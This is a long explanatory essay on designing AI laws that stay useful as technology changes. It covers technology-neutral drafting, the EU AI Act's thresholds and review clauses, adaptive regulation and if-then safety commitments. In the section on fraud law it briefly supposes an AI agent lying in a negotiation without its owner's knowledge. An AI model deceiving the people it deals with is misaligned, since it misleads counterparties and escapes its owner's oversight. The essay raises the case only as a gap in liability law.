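# Future-proofing AI governance: how a policy designed now could look five years on

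## What it means for an AI policy to last

AI governance is the set of rules, standards, institutions and working practices, public and private, that steer artificial intelligence. AI policy is the part that public authorities make. It tends to take years to write, and AI can change a lot in that time. At the end of 2021, ChatGPT was a year away, language models were mostly a product for programmers, and a good coding assistant could suggest the next few lines of a program. At the end of 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The strongest models work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. An AI law drafted in 2021 was written for a technology that barely resembled today's, and people drafting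 policy now for 2031 have little reason to expect less change over the next five years.

### Three meanings of "future-proof"

Governments often promise that a new technology law will be "future-proof". People use the word in at least three senses, and each would lead a drafter to write a rather different law.

In the strictest sense, a policy lasts only if its text stays unchanged. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an essay on EU law, defines future-proof rules as ones "designed to endure technological change unchanged". It argues that this ambition is hopeless for AI because nobody can predict how AI will develop.

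In a looser sense, a law is future-proof if it still serves its purpose, even if its details have changed. Ibáñez Colomo (2022), in *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time*, studied one such law, the EU's 2002 framework for telecommunications. The legislature fixed the objectives, such as competition and consumer protection, and left regulators to choose the means. In the current version, a regulator reviews each market about every five years. If one company still dominates, competition is unlikely to develop on its own, and ordinary competition law cannot deal with the problem, the regulator chooses a remedy from a set list. The remedies range from making the company publish its terms to controlling its prices and even separating its functions. The regulator has to withdraw the remedy once the market has become competitive.

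In the remaining sense, a law is future-proof if the authorities can change it through an orderly procedure. In *Future-proofing legislation for the digital age*, Ranchordás and van 't Schip (2020) call for laws that can adapt to innovation. They recommend wider use of impact assessments and of experimental legislation, which applies for a limited time or to a limited group so that lawmakers can see its effects before committing to it.

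Much of the disagreement over future-proofing comes from mixing up different senses of what it means for a policy to last. Ibáñez Colomo concludes that the telecommunications framework largely kept up with an industry that changed almost beyond recognition. It did so because regulators kept revising the obligations under it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls future-proofing a fantasy, but it also recommends revision, through "adaptive regulation" with modular rules and several kinds of event that can trigger changes. The two positions probably overlap a good deal. The remaining dispute would be over how much of a law can change before it becomes a new law.

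Purpose is the best of the three yardsticks, because a text can survive unchanged for decades without doing anything useful, and a legislature can follow proper procedure while amending a law until it no longer protects anyone. A future-proof policy is therefore one that still serves its purpose after the technology has changed, whether or not anyone has amended its text. This definition leaves open whose purpose counts, since later legislatures may want something different from the one that passed the law. This happened in telecommunications, where Ibáñez Colomo found that every review of the framework moved it further from its original principles.

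### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

One reason laws on technology age badly is the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than anyone can make or amend laws. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, described technology speeding up while legislatures were gridlocked, agencies' rules grew rigid and courts moved slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

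American email law is an example of a policy that outlasted the conditions it was written for. Under the text of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the police need no warrant to get private email that is more than 180 days old. Storage was scarce in the 1980s, and a message left on a provider's server for half a year looked abandoned. Now people keep decades of correspondence there. In *DelBene Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Warrants for Emails, Digital Records*, the office of Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress, blames the rule on outdated storage capabilities. The bill would end the 180-day rule. Its sponsors introduced it on June 2, 2026, forty years after the original act, according to *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026), from the office of Warren Davidson. The rule does less harm in practice than its text suggests,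 because Justice Department policy and many courts now treat a warrant as necessary, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American law.

The lag extends beyond legislatures. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls the pacing problem "probably the greatest challenge" for effective governance. In the same report, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains that an international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years to develop. AI moved from the code-completion tools of 2021 to the agents of 2026 in about the same time.

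A fast enough legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge as well as speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

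The car is an example. In 1905 an officer of the British motorists' associations listed topics for a royal commission on motor cars and named road dust as the main cause of public feeling against them, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*. People also worried about fatal accidents, and Hansard (1906), the record of Parliament, contains a question to the government about them. Better road surfaces dealt with most of the dust, but exhaust fumes turned out to be a much larger and longer-lasting problem. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on how societies manage such dangers, the clean-up began only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. By then, many companies, workers and commuters depended on cars as they were.

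*Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of experience that refute the starkest form of the dilemma, in which no society can ever control a technology's harms. A new machine may do damage through a familiar mechanism. Chemists understand the pollutants an engine emits, for example, whatever its design. The hard cases, according to the article, are harms with a newly discovered cause, harms that depend on how people respond to the technology, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. Much of AI seems to belong with the hard cases, though surely not all of it. Fraud and hiring discrimination are old harms that the law already covers, whether or not someone uses a model to commit them.

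Collingridge did not think the dilemma was a reason to give up either. Since mistakes are certain, he wanted societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could find early and correct cheaply, and to keep several technical options open so they would not depend on one.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Lawmakers are used to not knowing the future, but some kinds of ignorance are more severe than others. Suppose a town is considering a flood wall that would cost £300,000 a year. A flood would do £50 million of damage, which the wall would prevent, and a long run of records puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 100 each year. Without the wall, the expected damage is £50 million × 0.01, or £500,000 a year, so the town should build it. This is a decision under risk, because the town knows the possible outcomes and their odds.

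Now suppose the climate is shifting and the old records no longer help. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10. The expected damage is £50,000 a year on the first estimate and £5 million on the second, so the same calculation supports opposite decisions, and the town cannot settle the matter by calculating more carefully. It has moved towards deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

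Much of AI policy deals with outcomes whose odds are unknown and whose value is disputed. For example, no record of past cases gives the odds that AI agents will do most office work by 2031, and two people who agreed on the odds might still disagree about whether to welcome it. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021), a paper on whether public bodies should use machine learning in their own decisions, describes a worse position, in which decision-makers don't know all the possible consequences, or all their own options, or where the problem begins and ends. It gives three reasons why AI policy is in that position: AI is vaguely defined, the results of using it are uncertain, and the technology changes faster than the rules for it (the pacing problem). Legislators have since settled on working definitions, but the other two reasons look at least as strong as they did in 2021.

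### What can change under a policy

The obvious change is in what AI can do. A rule that requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine does little to regulate an agent that moves money between their accounts.

Who builds AI and how they build it can also change. Duties that apply to a few large companies matter less once a small firm can download a strong model and modify it. The uses of AI change too, sometimes without any change in the technology. For example, an office that bought a model to edit its letters might start using it to screen benefit claims.

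A policy can also fail because of changes in politics or staffing, even if the technology doesn't change. An election can bring in a majority that dislikes the law, or a budget cut can leave the office that enforces it without engineers. Such changes get less attention than a new model does.

### Some legal and technical terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training. Developers supply data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the outputs are good enough. Many older systems did one job, such as scoring loan applications. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so the same model may write a birthday poem in one product and help a doctor with a diagnosis in another. This makes any law that sorts AI by its intended use hard to apply.

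Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data comes to about 9 × 10^24 operations. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off in these units: developers whose models lie above it have duties that others do not. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But the figure measures effort, and only stands in for ability. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the operations, a dangerous model can slip under the line without anyone having changed the law or broken it.

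The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets duties according to the danger of each use of AI. It bans a few practices outright, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, and imposes light duties or none on the rest. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. Under that chapter, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise.

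How long a policy lasts depends heavily on whether its numbers and definitions are in a statute or in an agency's rule. Normally only the legislature can amend a statute, and it must go through the same long process used to pass it. An agency can amend its own rule by a shorter procedure, as long as it stays within the powers a statute gives it. Similarly, the European Commission can use a delegated act to change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure.

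A statute's requirements can stop fitting the agency standard they depend on. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, include the case of American air pollution law, in which Congress tied a set of clean-up requirements to the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Anyone who read the whole statute with the future in mind could have foreseen that the standard would change while the requirements stayed the same, and that enforcing them as written would have become absurd.

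### The main views

People who write about AI policy draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Some would write the law about effects and functions, without naming any technology, so that it also covers future ones. Others expect any law to become outdated, and want it to include monitoring, review dates and powers of amendment from the start. Specialists in deep uncertainty would test each draft against many possible futures and choose one that does acceptably in most of them, even if it is the best in none, which they call a robust policy. Another group thinks a policy's success depends more on institutions than on technology, and would spend first on the staff, skills and legal powers of the public bodies that apply the rules. Writers also disagree about whether to wait for evidence of how AI does harm or to act sooner, while the technology is still easy to change.

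## Writing rules that do not name a technology

One way to keep a law from becoming outdated is to avoid naming a technology in it. A technology-neutral law regulates effects or functions, whatever technology produces them. A ban on selling toys that choke children, for instance, also covers toys not yet invented. The EU has drafted telecommunications, data protection and cybersecurity law on this principle for years. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission promised a definition of AI that would be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible".

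### The case for general rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the purest form of the approach. He thinks most of the law that AI needs already exists in the general rules on fraud, negligence, property and contract that courts developed over centuries. Robbery is wrong because it deprives someone of their property, whether the robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun.

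Defamation by a chatbot is a harder test because no person writes the false statement. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. But American defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the words. The defendant must have published a false and damaging statement and been at fault, usually through carelessness. In 1983 a phone company in Georgia faced liability for libel because its directory had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that, by the same reasoning, an AI developer is liable if a better design would have prevented the false statement, or if the developer learns of the statement and keeps publishing it.

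Dickinson's historical example is the lift. Nineteenth-century courts asked whether a building's owner had taken reasonable care, and courts still ask that. Legislatures added detailed rules, many of which became outdated. Minnesota, for example, required licensed attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people, but push-button lifts later made attendants unnecessary. The example is less one-sided than Dickinson makes it, though, because some of the early statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which lifts still have.

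General rules are also harder to dodge. If a rule names one technique, a company can switch to another that does the same harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites the EU's law on genetically modified organisms as a rule that encourages such switching. And a rule that favours no product gives established companies less to lobby for. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further and argues that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such.

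If general rules work this well, the pacing problem is smaller than it looks. *Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) rejects the idea that technology leads and the law follows. It compares how different societies dealt with the printing press, cameras, computers and drones. The same invention did not lead to similar legal changes everywhere, as it should have if technology drove the law. An alternative view is that the law states values, and technology has to conform to them.

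Courts apply those values through purposive interpretation, which means reading a provision in light of its purpose. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, prohibits unreasonable searches. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied it to a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car. Justice Alito observed that practical limits had historically been the main protection of privacy, since following someone for weeks used to take many officers. *US v. Jones and Technology's Displacement of Values*, from MTLR, a technology law review at the University of Michigan, argues that when a technology removes such a protection, courts can use existing law to counter the loss without waiting for the legislature. Otherwise people's privacy would shrink with every improvement in surveillance. The ban on unreasonable searches is much older and vaguer than the 1986 email law, but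 it has aged better, since it gave courts grounds to require warrants where the email law did not.

A court can only act when someone brings a case, perhaps years after the harm, and it can only enforce values already in the law. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four types: a possible need for laws to ban, restrict or encourage it; uncertainty about how existing rules apply; rules that cover too much or too little; and rules that have become obsolete. Technology-neutral drafting helps most with obsolescence. It often makes uncertainty worse, because broad principles need more interpretation, and it can't replace a new law where one is needed.

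### Three senses of neutrality

People who praise neutrality may mean any of three things by it, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies. A law is neutral between technologies if it treats those that do the same job alike. It is neutral in wording if its terms will still fit later technologies. It is neutral in effect if it avoids steering which technologies succeed.

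A drafter might want to stop software that sorts job applications from unfairly rejecting older people. To stay neutral between technologies, the drafter could write that no employer may use any selection method that puts older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. The same test would then apply to the software and to a manager reading CVs.

A drafter who mainly wanted the wording to last could instead regulate "any automated means of assessing applicants". That wording would cover a keyword filter from the 1990s, a language model, and whatever replaces language models. But the rule would treat software more strictly than it treats a prejudiced manager, so it isn't neutral between technologies.

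Neutrality in effect is harder to achieve, because it depends on who can comply. For example, a law might require employers to give every rejected applicant the exact factors and weights behind the decision. This rule names no technology, but a simple scoring formula can easily meet it and a large neural network probably can't, so the law pushes the market towards formulas. A drafter could avoid this by setting a required result, such as a limit on the gap in rejection rates between equally qualified older and younger applicants, and letting employers choose how to reach it. But a legislature that thinks opaque hiring systems are a problem in themselves might want the push, and neutrality in effect would stop it from acting against them.

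### How neutral is the EU AI Act?

The AI Act is only partly technology-neutral. Its definition of an AI system names no technique. Roughly, it covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Most duties depend on a system's purpose. They require results, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leave technical details to standards.

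The chapter on general-purpose models is different because its duties apply to a kind of model, regardless of how it is used. It also relies on training compute. The Act sets a compute threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines treat a lower one, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to separate tiers for such models, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

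In a 2025 analysis of the Act, Atte Ojanen views that chapter more favorably. He examined nine policy documents, including the final law, that mentioned neutrality or future-proofing. Most treated the two as nearly the same, but industry groups tended to use the terms to mean room for innovation, while civil society groups meant lasting protections. He found that the neutral definition helped the Act cover new systems, and that the chapter on general-purpose models, though the least neutral part, kept the Act from being badly out of date. He concludes that durability depends on whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes, and that neutral drafting can do either.

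Some of the weaknesses Ojanen found were in the neutral parts. Providers of high-risk systems only have to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but AI's abilities often surprise its developers. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas already on it. These findings come from reading legal texts, so they are evidence of what the Act could cover, not of how well anyone will enforce it. Ojanen calls the Act's durability merely potential. Other specialists seem to be divided on the value of neutrality. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, the Act's neutral definition got the same average score as its risk-based approach, but the experts disagreed more about the definition.

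Meyers and colleagues are more worried about how the Act divides up responsibility. It assumes that one company makes a model, another builds it into a system, and a "deployer" uses the system at work, and it gives each separate duties. They object that this is only one way to organise the business, and that the EU may hold back others by writing it into law. They recommend "value-chain neutrality", under which the law wouldn't favour one division of labour between companies over another without a good reason.

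Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, is a clear example. The small model can perform almost as well as the large one at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model counts as part of the large one if the same developer trained both. That rule doesn't apply when another company does the distillation, so the small model may fall below the compute threshold even if it poses the same dangers. Two companies could therefore have different duties for nearly identical models, depending on whether they also trained the large one.

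Online catalogues of models fit the scheme badly too. Microsoft's catalogue had more than 1,700 models when the paper came out. The companies that run such catalogues are well placed to warn everyone who uses a faulty model, but the Act's definition of a distributor covers suppliers of AI systems, and the catalogues mostly supply models.

Telecommunications law had made a similar mistake. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that conveys signals, a definition that sounded neutral but suited companies that ran phone networks. Internet services such as Skype did the same job for callers but fell outside many of the rules until the EU changed the definition.

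Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model catalogues, supported the CERRE project, although the authors state that the views are their own. Their proposal is fairly moderate. They accept that giving one company the main responsibility can help before release. After release, when unexpected harms may appear, they want every company in the chain to share the information needed to fix them. It seems sensible to keep a named company responsible at the start, because if a duty falls on everyone, each company can leave it to the rest. When legislators were drafting the Act, model makers and system makers were each arguing that the other should answer for the risks.

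### Neutrality as delegation

When a legislature writes a technology-neutral law, it doesn't settle which technical facts matter, so someone else must later decide how the law applies to a particular technology. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (Almada, 2024) defines technology-neutral regulation as "nothing more—and nothing less" than delegation of the power to decide what the law requires of certain technologies.

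Under the AI Act, the Commission often decides what general wording covers. People could argue from the Act's definition about whether a spreadsheet that fits a trend line "infers" how to produce its output, so the Commission issued guidelines, which Meyers and colleagues describe as less neutral than the Act itself. For high-risk systems, much of the power to decide goes to CEN and CENELEC, private European standards bodies in which industry has a lot of influence. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a committee then has to work out what that means for a given product. Under the general rules that Dickinson favours, judges and juries make the equivalent decisions.

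In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada asks who can use the delegated power, what safeguards apply, and whether the arrangement furthers the regulators' aims. These questions matter because a technical choice can also be a choice about values. For example, someone has to decide how often a system that screens benefit claims may wrongly accuse a claimant, and voters could reasonably expect a say in that decision. Ojanen has the same worry about private standards bodies.

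*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests putting broad principles in the statute and having regulators issue more specific guidelines, since guidelines are easier to amend than statutes. This passes the hard choice about the technology from the legislature to regulators, who will know more when they make it but may be harder for voters to hold to account.

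### When a law's organising idea fails

The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for "mistaking breadth for resilience". The Act's definition of an AI system was broad enough to cover ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did not fit the law's organising idea that each system has an intended purpose from which regulators can work out its risk.

That idea is even harder to apply to agents. An agent might book flights in the morning, rank job applicants at noon and write advertisements in the afternoon. Only the ranking is a high-risk use, so the agent's legal category could change several times a day. Meyers and colleagues point out that the accuracy requirement is also awkward, because it assumes there is a right answer to measure the system against. There is no right answer when an agent haggles over a price. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*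 concludes that no amount of "definitional elasticity" could have prepared a law for agents.

American copyright law has a similar problem. It protects original works of authorship in any medium "now known or later developed", but courts have struggled to apply that wording to AI, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. The drafters anticipated new ways of recording a work, but probably not works without a human author.

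The AI Act arguably wasn't technology-neutral, even where its wording named no technology, because it assumed that software has one intended purpose. That assumption depends on how companies design and sell software. Fraud law instead concerns one person deceiving another for gain, which changes far more slowly than software does.

General law has its own organising ideas, however, including fault. Dickinson admits that fault is hard to prove when, for example, a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can trace the error to a particular decision. But courts have dealt with this difficulty before. If an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, they can presume carelessness and make the defendant prove otherwise. In the litigation over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves, a court let claims proceed even though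 the claimants' expert couldn't identify the software bug with certainty. Courts can also drop the need to prove fault, as American courts did for some defective products in the twentieth century. Or they could treat an AI's conduct as reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for all the people and machines that do the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes. Judges could adopt any of these approaches without a new statute.

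*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* instead proposes keeping rights and liability in the statute and putting technical thresholds in rules that are easier to change. This would help when a threshold goes out of date, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem with the concept of intended purpose, which ran through the whole Act.

### Where neutral rules work, and where they struggle

Technology-neutral rules work best where the harm is familiar, the victim can be identified, and a court can remedy the harm afterwards. Much of discrimination and product liability law meets these conditions. A rejected applicant, for example, may be able to challenge a pattern of results without knowing how the software works. Fraud law mostly meets them too, but it normally requires a person who knew that a statement was false, so a claim could fail if an AI agent lies in a negotiation without its owner's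 knowledge. Consumer law against deceptive practices often avoids this problem because it doesn't always require proof of intent.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that neutral rules also suit AI built for a single task. The maker of a loan-scoring system knows what the system is for, and so which laws apply, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't know this in advance.

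It is hard to write technology-neutral duties that apply to developers before they release a model. Suppose a legislature wants companies to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt yet, so there is no claim for a court to hear. A general duty to take care doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or who must receive the results.

The threat of paying damages later may be too weak as well. Say a company is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Safety work costing $200 million would halve that chance. The work would prevent expected damage of 0.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so it is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected saving is only 0.5 per cent of $10 billion, or $50 million. If it cared only about money, it would skip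 the work.

A legal duty to do the work before release would deal with this, but legislators have to choose which developers it applies to, and "all developers" would include students and hobbyists. This is much of the appeal of compute thresholds, despite their faults. Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as a technologically neutral alternative that is harder to game. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, which is too late to decide whether its developer had to test it beforehand.

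## Writing revision into the law

A compute threshold written into law will eventually need updating. Under adaptive regulation, the law provides for this from the start. It names the people who will monitor how it is working, sets dates or events that require them to review it, and gives them a procedure for changing it.

### The case for planned change

Thibault Schrepel, who teaches law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues for adaptive regulation in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*. He points out that engineers can make a coat waterproof because water obeys the same physical laws every year, but lawmakers have no such constant to design around with AI. If the rules stay fixed, companies find ways around them, or the rules lock in assumptions that are no longer true.

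Schrepel proposes keeping technical thresholds out of the statute, along with three other design principles. Regulators should get a steady flow of machine-readable data on the law's effects. Several bodies should be able to start a review, including a national authority that keeps seeing the same harm. Regulators should also record what they changed and why, and share the record with the people who administer related laws.

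Schrepel wants revisions to be able to loosen rules as well as tighten them. Legislatures seldom repeal rules that turn out to be pointless, and small companies suffer most from the rules that remain. When Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for a pause on the AI Act, Schrepel replied in The Regulatory Review that a pause would only postpone the same rigid rules unless the EU also built in ways to adjust them based on experience.

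He admits that monitoring misses some of the law's effects. Regulators can count complaints, incidents and compliance costs, but not the companies that nobody founded because of the law. Comparing countries with stricter and looser rules gives a rough idea, as does asking investors which projects they dropped.

### The tools

The mildest tool is the review clause, which requires or allows a reassessment of the law at set times. These clauses are now common practice in EU law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024). A review clause doesn't guarantee a change, because the reviewers can always conclude that the law is fine. Schrepel would require them to either propose a change or publish their reasons for leaving the law unchanged.

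A sunset clause is harsher than a review clause. The law, or part of it, expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas a law with a review clause stays in force even if everyone is too busy to review it.

Delegated acts suit lists and numbers, which go out of date quickly and which a full legislature has little reason to debate line by line. Technical standards go into finer detail. In the EU, regulators presume that a company complies with the law if it follows an officially recognised standard, so a committee can change what companies do by revising the standard, without an amendment to the statute.

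In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan, for a limited time before putting it on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council, which amended the AI Act, requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027, on its own or with other countries. Sandboxes are probably better at exposing badly drafted rules than at measuring danger, because companies volunteer for them and one that plans to cut corners is unlikely to apply.

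The last tool is the conditional rule, which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. People in AI policy usually call this an if-then commitment. Planners who work under deep uncertainty use the same tool and speak of signposts and triggers.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) gives the standard form: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if those safeguards are missing. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure ordinary users can't get that help.

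The rule is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Someone who thinks no model will help with such weapons before 2035 expects the rule to require almost nothing except testing until then, while someone who thinks a model will do so next year expects the safeguards to apply at that point.

The "if" has to be observable, though, and tests of a model's abilities are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A rule that required proof would not have applied yet. Whoever writes a conditional rule therefore has to decide what happens when the tests are unclear, and that decision may matter more than where the threshold is.

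Most if-then commitments in AI have been promises by companies, and the companies have revised them. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that stopping while less careful developers carried on might not make anyone safer.

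These changes were partly justified, because some of the early thresholds were vague and a company that learns more about testing ought to rewrite them. But OpenAI and Anthropic also loosened what they had committed to do if a threshold was met, and they did so as competition made those commitments more expensive, which is when an if-then commitment is supposed to hold. Each company had written the condition, judged whether its models met it, and kept the power to change the consequence.

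A law can give those jobs to different people. It can also make revisions public. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, a large developer can still weaken the promises in its published safety framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Eight EU laws and fourteen criteria

Schrepel measured how far eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 provide for their own revision, checking each against fourteen criteria in four groups. The laws include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, and the Chips Act on semiconductors.

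Three of the criteria concern monitoring: whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether any of it arrives in real time, and whether software can read it. Another three concern triggers: whether the law defines indicators for when to change it, sets a timetable for reviews, and makes those reviews compulsory. Four concern the means of change, such as which parts the Commission can amend without going back to the legislature, and whether it can loosen duties as well as tighten them. The remaining four concern learning: whether some body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, and whether the law requires consultation and an impact assessment first.

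About three quarters of the laws require some collection of data on their effects, according to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*. Two require machine-readable reporting. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. But six of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission decide whether to act on a review, and only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight.

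The finding about the Commission has more to do with the EU's treaties than with how these laws were drafted. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, though Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, can ask it to. But a law could let other bodies force a review, though not a proposal. Schrepel suggests, for instance, that a group of countries with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population should be able to demand a review.

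These counts are a useful inventory, but they don't show whether laws that meet more of the criteria age better. Some criteria also matter more for some laws than for others. For example, a live data feed makes sense for a platform that shows millions of adverts an hour, but makes less sense for a hospital that buys one diagnostic system a year.

The AI Act compared well with the other laws. It was one of two with concrete indicators for measuring its performance, and it had the most elaborate arrangements for learning. Its AI Board of national representatives can recommend changes to the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Act's first two years therefore give some idea of what such provisions achieve in practice.

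### How the AI Act can change

The Act has a whole calendar of reviews. The European Commission's text of *Article 112* includes these:

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| August 2028, then every four years | Whether the high-risk list needs new areas, which systems need extra transparency, and how well supervision works |
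| August 2028, once | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, has enough powers and resources |
| August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency |
| August 2031, once | Enforcement |

The first yearly review was due in August 2025. The European Commission missed that date and told a member of the European Parliament that it would finish in April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). The Council received the Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) on 20 May, nine months late.

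By then lawmakers had acted without the yearly review. The Commission had acknowledged that the Act's bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes, and in March Parliament voted for an explicit ban on AI "nudifier" systems as part of a wider package of amendments. Even the yearly review, the most frequent one scheduled, was too slow to keep up with the scandal. The clause requiring it at least let members of Parliament ask about a missed deadline, but they didn't need the review to see the problem.

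Between full amendments, the Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act. It can add uses, and under paragraph 3 of *Article 7* it can also remove a use if the use no longer poses any significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* wrongly objects that the Commission can't remove uses.

The Act does favour keeping uses on the list, however. To add a use, the Commission has to find that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there, but to remove one, it has to find no significant risk. If a type of exam-marking software was dangerous in 2024 but has since improved until its risk is modest, the Commission can't remove it from the list, even though the risk is now too low to justify adding it. Schrepel's complaint about one-way change is overstated, but the asymmetry is real. A legislature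 might want that asymmetry if it thinks that wrongly removing a protection does more harm than keeping an unnecessary one.

He also overstates how free the Commission is to ignore its reviews. He writes that it "may" propose amendments in response to new technology, but the Act's word is "shall", followed by "if necessary". The Commission therefore has a duty, though a weak one, because it judges what is necessary.

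The same formula governs the compute threshold for systemic risk. *Article 51* (European Commission) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

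Part of the difficulty may be that the Act doesn't specify whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. It gives two examples of developments that might call for a change: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. If better algorithms let developers get the same dangerous ability from a tenth of the operations, a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall to 10^24. If cheaper computing brings dozens of ordinary models over the threshold, one meant to single out the most advanced models should rise, perhaps to 10^26. The phrase "state of the art" supports the second reading, but the chapter's purpose is to control systemic risk, which supports the first. The legislature thus delegated a political choice as well as a calculation, without quite saying so. A clearer provision would have stated the threshold's purpose, for instance to cover the ten or so most capable models,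 or every model above a certain level of danger.

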